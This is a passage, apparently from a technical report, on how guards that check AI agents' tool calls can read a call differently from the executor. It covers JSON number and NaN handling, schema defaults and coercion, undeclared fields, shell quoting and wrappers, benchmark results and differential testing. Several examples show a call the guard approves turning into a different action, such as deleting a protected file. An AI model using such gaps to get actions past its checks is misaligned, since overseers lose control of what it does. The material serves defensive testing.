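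Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested 24 documents with unusual types, 20 of which contained an integer too large for 64 bits. At least one of the two official MCP kits accepted 22 of these documents. For 21 of the 22, one kit accepted the document and the other rejected it, so none of these disagreements was a parser differential in the sense used here. Twenty of them repeat the same finding about large integers, and the other involved a number in quotation marks.

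In the study, one kit accepted integers above 2⁵³ and the other rejected them, so the shop would mainly see refunds fail visibly. Another component, which the study calls stack Y, had a more serious problem. It accepted the long integers, stored them as floating point and lost their last digits without reporting an error.

Floating point also has special values that JSON excludes, including infinity and `NaN` ("not a number"), the result of dividing zero by zero. Python's parser accepts `NaN` by default and reads `1e999`, a valid JSON number, as infinity. One of the MCP kits rejected both. An agent could produce `NaN` by accident, for instance by averaging a customer's payments when there are none.

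Comparing `NaN` with any number gives false, so two apparently equivalent rules treat it differently:

```text
refuse if amount >= 500        NaN is not refused
allow only if amount < 500     NaN is not allowed
```

The second form is safer because a value the policy's author did not foresee leads to a refusal. Rejecting `NaN` in the guard's parser is simpler. If the guard rewrites calls, its serializer also matters. JavaScript's serializer writes `NaN` as `null`, which a tool may then treat as a missing amount.

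Text causes fewer problems. JSON lets a writer replace any character with a code, so `Müller` and `M\u00fcller` are the same name. Every pair of parsers in the study agreed on the three documents with such codes. A guard only has to compare the decoded strings. If it compared the undecoded text of a call with the customer's name on file, it could refuse a valid refund because one program had written the `ü` as a code.

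Programs can disagree about the length of a string because TC39 lets each program treat some characters, including most emoji, as one unit or two. If a note to the customer contains a parcel emoji, the guard might count exactly 100 characters, which is the limit, while the executor counts 101. Cutting a note in the middle of such a character can leave half the character behind, and Bray says programs that receive the result behave unpredictably. A policy that limits text length should specify the unit of length.

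### Strings offered as numbers

A model sometimes writes `"amount": "42.50"`, with quotation marks around a value that the schema declares as a number. Changing arguments to fit a schema is called schema coercion. In Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's tests, one official MCP kit turned the string `"12"` into the number 12, and the other rejected it. Parsers that return generic objects kept the string, since they do not use the schema.

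If the executor coerces the amount and the guard does not, the guard has to compare a string with its limit. Some languages report an error when comparing a string with a number, and others convert the string. The worst outcome is when the guard has also stored its limit as a string, perhaps because it came from a configuration file. Most languages compare strings character by character, so `"1000"` comes before `"500"`, and a refund of 1,000 would count as below a limit of 500.

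Coercion can also damage identifiers. JSON numbers cannot have leading zeros, so a shop with account numbers such as `0047110815` has to send them as strings. If the executor's schema declares an integer and the executor converts the string to match, the account becomes 47110815. A guard that checked the original string would have looked up the owner of a different account, or of no account. Similarly, a product code such as `12E4` would become 120,000 if converted to a number.

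Boolean values written as strings can also be misread. For example, a model might write the string `"false"` for a refund tool's `notify_customer` argument. Some libraries parse the word and convert it to false, but Python's built-in `bool` treats every non-empty string as true, so a tool that used it would notify the customer.

Doing the coercion once, before the guard runs, removes these differences for the same reason as with the German-style amount. If that is not possible, the guard can reject any value whose type does not match the schema.

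### A refund with no currency

Suppose the original refund call, which leaves out the currency, is for a customer who paid 42.50 euros. The shop allows refunds only in the currency of the original payment, but, as in the earlier example, the guard's rule does not apply when a call has no currency. Assume that both programs read the account number exactly.

The guard validates the call, and it passes because both required fields are present. The schema declares `"default": "USD"`, but in JSON Schema a default is a piece of information for whoever reads the schema, and a validator need not add it to the call. In the study, the two ordinary validators, Ajv for JavaScript and jsonschema for Python, left such a call unchanged. Only a wrapper that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz had included to isolate this behavior filled in the defaults. The executor in this example does the same:

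```text
b:         {"account_number": 9314067825501847, "amount": 42.50}
guard:     account_number = 9314067825501847, amount = 42.50
executor:  account_number = 9314067825501847, amount = 42.50, currency = "USD"
```

The guard therefore allows the call, and the executor sends the customer 42.50 dollars. The guard would have refused that refund if the model had written `"currency": "USD"` itself.

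Having the guard refuse any call without a currency would close the gap, but it could stop the refund service from working. When the researchers forced six commercial models to call a tool with an optional field, five left the field out in all 40 calls. If those models treated `currency` the same way, the guard would refuse every refund. The shop would do better to make `currency` required in the schema, so that the model has to supply it and no program has to fill it in. OpenAI's strict mode had a comparable effect in the study, and every call it produced was complete.

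Alternatively, the guard can fill in the default before it applies the rule. The outcome then depends on whether its default is the one the executor uses:

| The guard's treatment of the missing field | Currency it checks | Decision | Currency the executor would use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it missing | None | Allow | USD, which violates the policy |
| Adds USD, as the executor does | USD | Refuse | USD |
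| Adds USD, but the tool's code uses the payment's currency | USD | Refuse | EUR, so a valid refund fails |
| Adds EUR from an old copy of the schema | EUR | Allow | USD, which violates the policy |

The third row shows a limit of schemas. A schema default must be a fixed value, but a tool's code can look up the original payment and choose the currency based on it. To match the tool, the guard would have to do the same lookup and get the same answer.

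If a Go program uses a typed decoder and declares the currency as an ordinary string, the decoded value is an empty string whether the field was missing, `null` or empty. A rule that checks for "no currency" then treats all three cases the same way. An executor that uses generic objects can keep them distinct, and might add the default currency only when the field is missing.

To find out how common such schemas are, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected the tools from the 100 most-used servers in Smithery, a public registry of MCP servers, and from six official reference servers. Of the 4,693 distinct schemas, 558 (11.9%) produced different arguments or verdicts depending on which component processed them. For 17 of these, validators gave different verdicts on whether the schema itself was valid. For the other 541, the tool received different arguments depending on whether a component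 filled in defaults.

That is a count of schemas on which programs could disagree. Actual disagreements are probably much rarer, because a model first has to omit the field, and the guard and the executor then have to treat the omission differently. Many defaults, such as the number of search results per page, will be irrelevant to any policy. Still, the affected schemas were spread over 64 of the 106 servers, so an organization that uses several MCP servers should expect to find some. Only about one tool in ten declared a default, so a team could realistically review the defaults by hand and mark those that a policy depends on.

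### Fields the schema does not declare

JSON Schema allows an object to contain extra fields unless the schema sets `additionalProperties` to `false`. None of the 5,778 tools in the survey did so at the top level of its arguments. A validator therefore accepts a refund call with any number of unknown fields, and what happens to them depends on the next program. In the study, the handlers in the official MCP kits dropped undeclared fields, while some gateways that translate between providers' formats forwarded every field.

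Misspelled field names are probably the most common way that allowing extra fields affects a refund. If the model writes `"curency": "EUR"`, the call is valid, because `curency` counts as an extra field and `currency` is optional. Any program that fills in the default then sets the currency to US dollars. The model chose the right currency, but the customer gets the wrong one, even if the guard and the executor agree completely. With `additionalProperties` set to `false`, the validator would reject the misspelled name, and the agent program could ask the model to correct it.

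Schema validation would not have stopped the `goodwill_credit` field in the earlier example either, because the schema allowed extra fields. A gateway that nobody considered part of the check may determine whether the credit reaches the refund service.

If `additionalProperties` is set to `false` and the tool's owner adds a new optional field, the guard will reject every call that uses the field until someone updates the guard's copy of the schema. These rejections are visible and easy to diagnose, and they give someone a reason to decide whether the policy should cover the new field. For a tool that moves money, the setting seems worth the occasional interruption.

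The setting also applies only to the object in which it appears. If the refund tool had an object argument called `payment`, the schema would have to forbid extra fields in that object separately.

### Two programs with different schema rules

Guards and executors can also apply different rules to the same schema, because JSON Schema has several versions. A schema can name the version it uses, though 99.8% of the tools in the survey had schemas that did not. The current MCP standard makes version 2020-12 the default in that case, but Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz note that each kit applies its own default.

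The rules for lists are one example. A report tool might take a list with a start date followed by a number of days:

```json
"period": {
  "type": "array",
  "items": [{ "type": "string" }, { "type": "integer" }]
}
```

In draft-07, an older version of JSON Schema, `items` can hold an array of schemas that gives the first and second items their own types. In 2020-12, `prefixItems` does this, and `items takes` a single schema. When the study tested a schema in the older form, the draft-07 validators accepted it and checked the arguments against it, while the 2020-12 validators rejected the schema itself.

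A rejected schema produces an error during setup, but a validator may also ignore a keyword that its version does not define, which is more dangerous. For instance, `unevaluatedProperties`, which JSON Schema gained in 2019, can forbid extra fields in schemas made up of several parts, but a draft-07 validator that ignores the keyword will allow those fields without warning. If a policy relies on the schema to keep out unknown fields, the author has to know that the guard's validator enforces the keyword.

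The syntax for numeric limits has also changed. Schemas written for an early version of JSON Schema combined `"minimum": 0` with `"exclusiveMinimum": true` to require an amount above zero. In later versions, the syntax is `"exclusiveMinimum": 0`. All five validators in the study rejected a schema with the old form, so a team that copies schemas from an old system should find this problem quickly.

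Model providers impose their own rules on schemas. Google's Gemini API and OpenAI's strict mode each refused all 80 requests that contained a schema with `oneOf`, a keyword that lets an argument take exactly one of several forms. OpenAI's default mode accepted the same schema. A developer who wants to support every provider may simplify the schema for the model and leave the original in the guard. The tool then has two schemas that someone has to keep consistent.

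A guard and an executor can also come to disagree over time. A guard often keeps the approved copy of a schema after the tool server moves to a new release. If that release changes the default currency from dollars to euros, the guard and the executor will parse every refund identically but assume different currencies when a refund omits the field. Comparing the two copies whenever the server starts would reveal the change, as long as the tool's code follows its own schema. Naming the JSON Schema version in every schema also removes some of the guesswork about how to interpret it.

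### JSON text inside a string argument

Some tools take a string argument that contains another JSON document. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found 24 such tools on six of the servers they surveyed. All 24 mentioned it in the description of the tool, and none in the schema, which only declared a string. A refund tool might accept further settings in this form:

```json
{
  "amount": 42.50,
  "options": "{\"currency\": \"EUR\", \"original_payment\": 9007199254740993}"
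}
```

After the outer parse, the guard and the executor have the same string in `options`, so their parsers agree at the level the schema checks. The tool then parses that string, and every choice described above arises again. If the tool uses JavaScript, the payment number will change to 9007199254740992, and a guard that decodes only the outer document will not have parsed the number.

Schema checks do not cover the JSON inside the `options` string either. Constrained decoding ensures that `options` is a string, but the JSON inside it might lack a closing brace, name the currency twice or omit it. A rule that requires `currency` to match the payment would find no `currency` argument in the outer call.

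The models in the study faithfully copied JSON documents inside strings. When the researchers asked them to put a settings object into a string exactly as given, a 20-digit integer arrived unchanged in 92 of 93 calls. The models also tended to preserve oddities such as repeated names, so the finding that they write no repeated names in the call itself does not extend to JSON text inside a string. The inner parsers in Python, Go and Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, did not all handle the integers the same way.

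If a guard's policy depends on a value inside the string, the guard has to parse the string the way the tool does, and the team has to establish that this second pair of parsers agrees. Otherwise, the guard can treat the string as plain text, provided someone has read the tool's description or code closely enough to be sure that the policy doesn't depend on the string's contents. A developer who controls the tool can do better by declaring `options` as an object in the schema. The model can then write the settings directly as JSON, and the guard's ordinary parser and validator will cover them along with the rest of the call.

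## Passing a command through quoting and the shell

A shell command is the hardest argument for a guard to check because it is a program inside a string. It can set variables, run loops, start other programs and compute file names as it runs. As with JSON text inside a string argument, the guard and the executor can read exactly the same string and still interpret it as different actions. The problem is worse for shell commands because their meaning also depends on things outside the command.

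### From JSON to the program

Suppose an agent that tidies the shop's documents has to delete a file called `draft 2.txt`. It uses `rm`, the Unix program for deleting files, and calls a tool that runs shell commands:

```json
{"name": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "rm \"draft 2.txt\""}}
```

The file name changes form several times on the way to `rm`:

```text
JSON text:         "rm \"draft 2.txt\""
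after decoding:    rm "draft 2.txt"
shell's words:     rm   "draft 2.txt"
argument vector:   ["rm", "draft 2.txt"]
rm's reading:      no options, one file to delete
```

The JSON parser removes the outer quotation marks and the backslashes, and the agent's wrapper, the code that hands commands to a shell, passes on the result. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inspected six public agent systems in *QuoteBench*, a benchmark of shell quoting, and found a different method in each. Codex starts a new shell and supplies the command through its `-c` option, while SWE-agent sends it to a Bash session that stays open between commands. LangChain writes the command to a shell's standard input, Terminal-Bench types it into an interactive shell, and AutoGen saves generated code in a temporary file. OpenHands splits the command into arguments itself and starts the program without a shell.

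The shell now interprets the text. According to GNU's *Shell Operation*, part of the manual for the Bash shell, it first splits the text into words and operators, taking quotation marks into account. In the same step, it replaces aliases, which are user-defined abbreviations. It then parses the words into commands and performs expansions, which replace parts of the words with other text.

POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, divides shell expansion into four stages. Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, count seven components because the first stage covers four kinds of replacement.

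| Stage | What the shell does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replaces `~`, variables, embedded commands and arithmetic with their values | `$month` becomes `March` |
| 2 | Splits unquoted results into separate words | The value `March refunds.csv` becomes two words |
| 3 | Replaces file-name patterns with the names of matching files | `draft*.txt` becomes `draft 1.txt` and `draft 2.txt` |
| 4 | Removes quotation marks | `"draft 2.txt"` becomes `draft 2.txt` |

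Only the last stage changes the example command, but the order of the stages matters for other commands. For example, file names that come from a pattern keep their spaces because the shell splits words before it looks for matching files.

The shell then calls the operating system to run `rm` with the argument vector. The vector contains separate strings without the quotation marks, so `rm` has no information about whether the user typed any.

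The program still has to parse its own arguments. Most Unix programs treat an argument that begins with a dash as one or more options, so `rm` would try to read a file name such as `-refunds.csv` as a string of single-letter options. Many programs accept `--` to mean that only file names follow. POSIX has guidelines for option syntax, but programs can depart from them. The shell also accepts options that begin with a plus sign, an extension described in *SH(1P)* in the POSIX Programmer's Manual.

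Some arguments are written in yet another language. The command `grep 42.50 refunds.csv` searches a file for a pattern in which the dot matches any character, so it returns lines containing `42150` as well as `42.50`. The shell passes the argument to `grep` unchanged, but a guard that interpreted it as an amount would be wrong about what the search matches.

### A file name with a space

If the model leaves out the quotation marks, the shell splits the file name at the space:

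```text
command:           rm draft 2.txt
argument vector:   ["rm", "draft", "2.txt"]
```

The program receives two names and tries to delete two files. The result depends on the contents of the directory.

| Other files present | Files deleted | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Two |
| `2.txt` | `2.txt` | One, about `draft` |
| `draft` and `2.txt` | Both | None |

In every case, `draft 2.txt` still exists afterwards. With `-f`, `rm` prints no error for missing files, so all three runs would appear to succeed.

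Suppose the shop's policy lets the agent delete only files whose names begin with `draft`. A guard that treats everything after `rm` as one filename would allow `rm draft 2.txt`, and `rm` could then delete `2.txt`, which the policy protects.

Variables can cause the same split later. If a script stores the name with `file="draft 2.txt"` and then runs `rm $file`, Bash inserts the value, splits it and passes `rm` two names. Writing `rm "$file"` keeps the name whole. Adding quotation marks to the stored value instead does not help, because the shell removes only those that appeared in the command itself. `rm` would then receive the names `"draft` and `2.txt"`, each with a stray quotation mark.

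The arguments a command receives also depend on the shell. Zsh, the default interactive shell on macOS, does not split a variable's value unless the user changes a setting, so `rm $file` deletes the intended file. A guard that follows Bash's rules would predict the wrong arguments for this command in zsh.

### Quotation marks and backslashes

Programmers use quotation marks and backslashes to tell the shell which characters to treat as plain text. Single and double quotation marks work differently.

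| Form | Space | Dollar sign | Backslash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quotation marks | Separates words | Starts an expansion | Makes the next character plain text |
| Double quotation marks | Plain text | Starts an expansion | Special only before a few characters, including `$`, `"` and another backslash |
| Single quotation marks | Plain text | Plain text | Plain text |

Double quotation marks therefore protect a file name with spaces but not a price. If an agent writes a note to a customer with `echo "Refund of $42.50 approved"`, the shell reads `$4` as a request for its fourth argument. That argument is normally empty, so the note says `Refund of 2.50 approved`. Single quotation marks would keep the price, but text inside them cannot contain an apostrophe. To write `Customer's refund`, the model has to end the quoted text, add an escaped apostrophe and start quoting again:

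```sh
echo 'Customer'\''s refund'
```

The shell joins the three pieces into one word because no unquoted space separates them.

Backslashes multiply when several programs interpret them in turn. Suppose the agent has to print the Windows path `Reports\new` with `printf`, a program that also uses backslashes for special characters. Each layer turns a pair of backslashes into one, so the text needs twice as many for every layer it passes through:

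```text
output:              Reports\new                           1 backslash
printf's argument:   Reports\\new                          2
shell command:       printf "Reports\\\\new"               4
JSON text:           "printf \"Reports\\\\\\\\new\""       8
```

If a command passes through n layers of escaping that each double every backslash, one literal backslash takes 2ⁿ backslashes in the source text. It takes 16 with four layers, two of which are added when an API response carries the arguments as a JSON string inside another JSON document.

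If the model writes four backslashes in the JSON instead of eight, `printf` receives `Reports\new` and treats `\n` as a line break, so it prints `Reports` on one line and `ew` on the next without an error. Four is correct if the command uses single quotation marks, because the shell doesn't change the backslashes and only the JSON parser and `printf` halve them.

The doubling rule is safe but not always necessary. Inside double quotation marks, Bash keeps a backslash that comes before an ordinary letter, so `"a\b"` and `"a\\b"` are the same word, as Yang and colleagues point out. Telling reliably whether two commands do different things therefore requires applying the rules of the shell that will receive them, not just comparing their text.

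### Argument vectors and Windows command lines

On Unix, the operating system passes a program its arguments as a list of separate strings. Once the shell has built the list for `rm`, the boundaries between file names are fixed, and a guard placed at that point could read the same list as the program.

Windows gives a new program a single string called the command line, and the program splits it. Many programs rely on the C runtime, a standard library with its own rules for quotation marks and backslashes. The program that launches them has to write a string that those rules will split correctly. A folder name with a space and a final backslash is a typical difficulty:

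```text
intended argument:   C:\Refunds 2026\
incorrect:           "C:\Refunds 2026\"
correct:             "C:\Refunds 2026\\"
```

In the incorrect version, the last backslash makes the closing quotation mark part of the text, and the argument can run on into whatever follows it. The correct version doubles the backslash. Yang and colleagues write the rules for one argument s roughly as follows:

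```text
native(s) = ""                      if s is empty
            " + esc(s) + β(s) + "   if s contains white space
            esc(s)                  otherwise
```

Here esc(s) doubles any backslashes directly before each double quotation mark in s, then adds one more backslash before the mark. β(s) is a second copy of any backslashes at the end of s. The C runtime recovers s from native(s), which is the round-trip premise applied to one argument.

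The premise holds only if the receiving program uses those rules. Windows' older command interpreter, `cmd.exe`, uses different ones. A command passed to it ends at the first line break, so if a model writes a three-line command, only the first line runs. `cmd.exe` may also replace a name between percent signs with a variable's value, even if the sender meant it literally.

Windows shells can also corrupt arguments when they build the command line. According to Yang and colleagues, Windows PowerShell 5.1 may pass `console.log("test")` to a program as `console.log(test)`, so the program looks for a variable called `test` instead of printing the word. The compatibility layer used by Git Bash, a version of Bash for Windows, turns some pairs of backslashes into single ones and cuts off a quoted argument at 8,186 UTF-16 units (8,186 characters for ordinary English text).

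Unix and Windows also handle file-name patterns differently. A Unix shell replaces `draft*.txt` with the names of matching files before the program starts. On Windows, the program often receives the pattern itself and decides what it matches. A guard that checks the arguments just before the program starts would get the file names on Unix but might get only the pattern on Windows.

### What the text of a command determines

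The earlier notation treated the executor's parser as a function of the bytes it receives, E(b). A shell also needs its current state, σ:

```text
E(b, σ) = the programs to run, their argument vectors, and a new state σ'
```

The state includes variables, aliases, functions, settings and the working directory, and the shell also consults the file system. These commands show how the same text can have different effects:

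| Command | What else the result depends on |
|---|---|
| `rm "$file"` | The value of the variable `file` |
| `rm draft*.txt` | The files in the directory |
| `rm "draft 2.txt"` | The working directory, which an earlier `cd archive` may have changed |
| `rm notes.txt` | Whether `rm` is an alias for something else, such as `rm -i`, which asks before deleting |
| `rm "report $(date +%F).txt"` | The date, because the shell runs `date` and inserts its output |

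Aliases matter less for agents that run each command with `bash -c`, because Bash normally expands aliases only in interactive sessions. Working directories matter more for an agent like SWE-agent, whose session stays open, because a guard that receives one command at a time would have to track every earlier `cd`.

The shell can change its state while expanding a command's arguments. Greenberg and Blatt give an example of a command that adds one variable to another in an arithmetic expression, then prints the new value twice. Expansion can also run whole commands, such as `date`, so a guard sometimes cannot determine the arguments without running part of the command. Even then, the arguments may change before the shell runs the command. If the guard evaluates the last command in the table just before midnight and the shell runs it just after, they will get different file names.

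Under POSIX, the shell expands a command's arguments before its assignments, even though the assignments come first in the text. If `CURRENCY` was previously `USD`, then `CURRENCY=EUR echo "$CURRENCY"` prints `USD`. A guard that evaluated the command from left to right would get `EUR`.

### Formal models of the shell

Greenberg and Blatt turned these rules into a formal model called Smoosh. It represents the shell's state as a record and defines each small step by which a command changes that state. Smoosh can also run commands like an ordinary shell, which let the researchers test their definitions. In another mode, it simulates the operating system instead of making real system calls, and shows how an expansion proceeds.

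The researchers compared Smoosh with seven shells, including Bash, dash and zsh, using three test suites. Smoosh followed the POSIX standard most closely in all three. They also found bugs in four of the other shells, in the standard and in its official tests. These results are good evidence that Smoosh captures the POSIX rules, but testing does not prove that Smoosh and Bash agree on every command.

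POSIX would not support such a proof. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 places relevant to the shell where the standard calls a behavior "unspecified" and 17 where it uses "undefined". Two shells can follow the standard and still behave differently there. Smoosh implements one behavior for each, so a guard proved correct against Smoosh would need further evidence about the agent's shell, including its version. The comparison used the shells in Debian 9, a Linux release from 2017, and The Open Group (2024) has since published a new edition of POSIX.

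Parsing a shell script without running it is a separate problem. *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts* (Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen, 2017) explains that a word's role depends on its position. In `CC=gcc make`, `CC=gcc` sets a variable for the program `make`, but in `make CC=gcc` it is an argument. The word `for` starts a loop at the beginning of a command but is ordinary text after `ls`. In most programming languages, a parser can identify such words before it works out the program's structure, but a shell has to do both together.

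Aliases go further and make the general problem undecidable. A script based on the researchers' example shows why:

```sh
if ./is_month_end; then
  alias x="ls"
else
  alias x=""
fi
x for i in a b; do echo $i; done
```

If `./is_month_end` succeeds, the last line starts with `ls`, so `for` is a file name and the later `do` is a syntax error. If it fails, `x` disappears and the line is a valid loop. No procedure can predict whether an arbitrary program will succeed, so none can always determine how to parse the last line. Shells also have an `eval` command, which builds a new command from its arguments and runs it. The text of that command may not exist until the script is running.

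Lexing is undecidable for unrestricted scripts, but Jeannerod and colleagues show that it becomes decidable if scripts define aliases only at the top level, outside conditions and loops. In 31,521 installation scripts from Debian, they found two aliases, both at the top level, and 42 uses of `eval`. Their parser accepted 99.88% of the scripts and took 12 milliseconds on average. *Morbig* (Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen, 2018) describes the tool as a static parser for a well-defined and realistic subset of the shell language.

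Jeannerod and colleagues acknowledge that their parser may accept a script but give it the wrong parse tree. They designed the parser so that people could check it against the standard, copying the official grammar rules directly and adding about 250 lines of code for the irregular parts. By their count, Bash uses roughly 5,000 lines for a similar purpose, though it also supports a larger language. Someone writing a guard from scratch would have to reproduce a lot of this behavior.

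Even a perfect parse tree leaves some arguments unknown. Nearly a third of the `for` loops in the Debian scripts (1,147 of 3,564) iterated over expressions containing variables. Debian's maintainers write these scripts for a narrow purpose, so a model's commands may use a different mix of features.

A guard can confidently predict the arguments for a much smaller set of commands. If a command names one known program and every argument is in single quotation marks, the shell expands nothing inside them. The guard still has to check that no alias or function replaces the program's name, and it needs the working directory to resolve relative file names. For anything more complicated, the guard must either model the shell's state or refuse the command. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found that command checkers in deployed coding agents can read a command differently from the shell that runs it.

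### The effect of one extra parser

A wrapper can also change a correct command before the shell gets it. This often happens when a program inserts a command into a longer one, for example to run it on another computer. If the program puts double quotation marks around `rm "draft 2.txt"` without escaping the marks already there, the result is:

```sh
bash -c "rm "draft 2.txt""
```

The shell pairs the quotation marks from left to right, so the space after `draft` is no longer quoted:

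```text
outer command's arguments:   ["bash", "-c", "rm draft", "2.txt"]
inner command:               rm draft
```

The inner shell tries to delete a file called `draft`. It does not treat `2.txt` as a file, because a shell uses the word after a `-c` command only as its own name. If the guard checked the model's original command, it approved deleting a different file.

QuoteBench measures how often this kind of insertion breaks commands that language models write. Its 56 tasks fall into 14 families, such as writing a file, counting matching lines, renaming files and recording a change in Git. Each family has one ordinary task and three with difficult text, such as mixed quotation marks, line breaks or names that begin with a dash. In one task, the model has to save text that contains the word `date` between backticks. A simple `echo` command with double quotation marks would save today's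 date instead of the word, because the shell runs whatever is between backticks as a command.

The model gets one attempt and no feedback. A program then checks the final state, down to the bytes in a file, so any command that produces the right result passes. To test these checks, the researchers damaged correct results in 197 ways, and the checks rejected every damaged result.

The main experiment independently varied the prompt and how the command ran. The prompt told models either that their command would run directly or that a program would insert it between the double quotation marks of `bash -c "..."`. The two versions differed by one sentence, which gave no advice on quoting. The researchers then ran each stored reply both directly and through the unescaped wrapper, so any difference between the two runs of a reply came from the extra parser.

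The table gives the percentage of tasks passed in each combination.

| Model | Direct prompt, run directly | Direct prompt, extra parser | Wrapper prompt, run directly | Wrapper prompt, extra parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6 | 30.4 | 55.4 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 28.6 | 50.0 | 89.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 30.4 | 42.9 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 | 25.0 | 33.9 | 80.4 |
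| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4 | 28.6 | 67.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 26.8 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7 | 30.4 | 83.9 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6 | 19.6 | 80.4 | 14.3 |

For replies to the direct prompt, the extra parser lowered the success rate by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points. Of the 415 replies that worked when run directly, 123 still worked through the wrapper. The success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, by 28.6 to 57.1 points, because models use double quotation marks even in simple commands.

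When the prompt mentioned the wrapper, six of the eight models recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points. Qwen3.5-27B recovered nothing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did 5.4 points worse. Li and colleagues separate the parser's effect from the model's adjustment with a simple identity, in which the first letter stands for the prompt and the second for how the command ran (D for direct, W for wrapper):

```text
WW − DD  =  (DW − DD)  +  (WW − DW)

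GPT-5.6 Sol:   −3.6  =  −64.3  +  60.7
```

On whole tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 53 of 56 without the wrapper, 17 with it, and 51 when it was told about the wrapper. An evaluation that compared only 53 with 51 would suggest that the wrapper hardly mattered, although the model passed 36 fewer when it did not know about the wrapper.

The adjustment is specific to the wrapper described in the prompt. After the six models that adapted were told about the wrapper, their scores fell by 28.6 to 64.3 points when the researchers ran the commands directly. In another test, where the prompt described a wrapper with single quotation marks, GPT-5.6 Sol's replies passed 53 tasks with that wrapper but only 10 with the double-quoted one. A prompt that describes the wrapper therefore has to change whenever the wrapper does, or the adjustment will cause new errors.

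More reasoning did not make commands robust to a wrapper the model had not been told about. Among models with adjustable reasoning effort, success without that information stayed between 23.2% and 33.9% at every setting, except for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose replies did not change with the setting. When models were told about the wrapper, more effort helped some of them use the information. Claude Opus 4.8's recovery rose from 10.7 points at its lowest setting to 64.3 points at its highest.

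The repair is simple if a developer controls the wrapper. All 448 replies gave the same result as a direct run when the researchers escaped each one correctly before inserting it, and also when they ran the replies from temporary script files. Neither method fixed the 33 commands that were already wrong. In the earlier notation, escaping supplies a serializer s for which E(s(a)) = a, where a is now the command text. Putting quotation marks around the text without escaping it does not satisfy that premise.

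The same mistake is possible in JSON. For six of the models, the researchers pasted stored commands into a JSON string without escaping them, and success fell by 51.8 to 66.1 points. A standard JSON serializer caused no loss.

The wrapper was deliberately faulty, so the figures do not indicate how often agents damage commands in practice. But it does behave like a real connection. When the same replies were sent through `ssh`, a program for running commands on another computer, the loss was the same for seven models and within one task for the eighth. Five of the 17 public bug reports the researchers judged relevant also involved a second parser. The researchers chose the task families to cover known problems, and the model could not notice an error and try again, as a working agent often would.

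A model can still supply the wrong text when the shell is removed. In a small pilot with two models, 25 of 36 tasks passed with structured operations, compared with 35 with ordinary shell commands. Most failures came from models copying the markers that surrounded the text in the instructions.

An agent can correct only the mistakes it detects, and a program's exit status, which by convention is zero for success, is often misleading. In separate tests without the extra parser, Li and colleagues ran commands from six models on two versions of the standard Unix utilities. Some models wrote the command as plain text and others filled in a provider's shell tool. Most commands worked, but 23.4% to 47.0% of the failing runs, depending on the combination, exited with zero and left the wrong result.

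## Testing whether the checked call is the call that runs

To check whether the guard and the executor decode a call the same way, a team can give both programs the same call, compare the values they get, and investigate every difference. Exit statuses and ordinary logs don't show these values. This method, called differential testing, suits parsers because nobody has to work out the right answer for each input beforehand.

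### Differential testing of certificates and web requests

In *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, Brubaker, Jana and colleagues applied the method to software that checks website certificates. They collected 243,246 real certificates by scanning the internet, then randomly recombined their fields into 8,127,600 new certificates. These parsed as certificates, which random bytes would almost never have done, but many broke the certificate standard's rules or had combinations of fields that no real certificate contained.

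A script presented each certificate to every library and grouped the certificates by the results. For example, a certificate went into group 0-34-1 if one library accepted it, another rejected it with error 34 and a third rejected it with error 1. The libraries disagreed on 62,022 certificates, fewer than 1% of the total. These produced 208 distinct discrepancies, which the researchers traced to 15 causes by reading the libraries' source code. A test with real certificates would have missed most of the causes, because nothing in the original collection triggered them.

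A disagreement doesn't show which program is right. Most of the libraries rejected one unusual certificate chain although the standard permits it, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer. The method also cannot detect a mistake that every library makes. Neither limitation matters much for a guard's guarantee, which requires the guard and the executor to read a call the same way, even if both depart from the standard.

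Jabiyev, Sprecher and colleagues tested web servers in a similar way in *T-Reqs* (2021). Their tool generates HTTP requests from a context-free grammar and alters them, according to Kali Linux Tutorials' *T-Reqs-HTTP-Fuzzer*. It sends the same altered request to two servers and compares their responses. The Daily Swig's *A new tool discovers novel HTTP request smuggling techniques* reports that the researchers tested pairs from ten popular proxies and servers. They stress that neither program in a pair has to be faulty on its own, which is also true of a guard and an executor.

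In *Gudifu*, Jabiyev, Gavazzi and colleagues (2024) placed a small recording server behind each of six proxies to capture what the proxy forwarded. In 12 hours, 6,737,538 requests got through at least one proxy, but only 45,633 got through two or more. A test can therefore process millions of inputs and compare very few, so its report should give the number of comparisons. In *The HTTP Garden*, Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues (2024) argue that looking at proxies alone misses some discrepancies, because the most significant ones occur in the servers behind them. A team testing a guard likewise has to record what the executor decoded as well as what the guard sent.

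### The procedure for a tool call

The same method works for a refund or a shell command:

1. List every hop between the model and the effect, with the component that reads the call there and its version.
2. Collect recorded calls, and generate boundary cases from the call's grammar and the tool's schema.
3. Run each component's real code on every call, with a recorder in place of the final effect.
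4. Compare the decoded values and their types.
5. Sort the results into agreement, disagreement and rejection by one side.
6. For each changed call, find the first hop that changed it.
7. Repair that hop alone and run the same call again.
8. Repeat the test after every update.

Besides product names, the list of hops should include details of how each parser or shell is used. For a JSON parser, these are the library, whether the code decodes into a generic object or declared fields, and which copy of the schema it uses. For a shell, they are the program that starts it and the options that program passes. An update to any of these is a reason to repeat the test. When the MCP Go kit's maintainers replaced their parser, the new one had a name-matching fault of its own.

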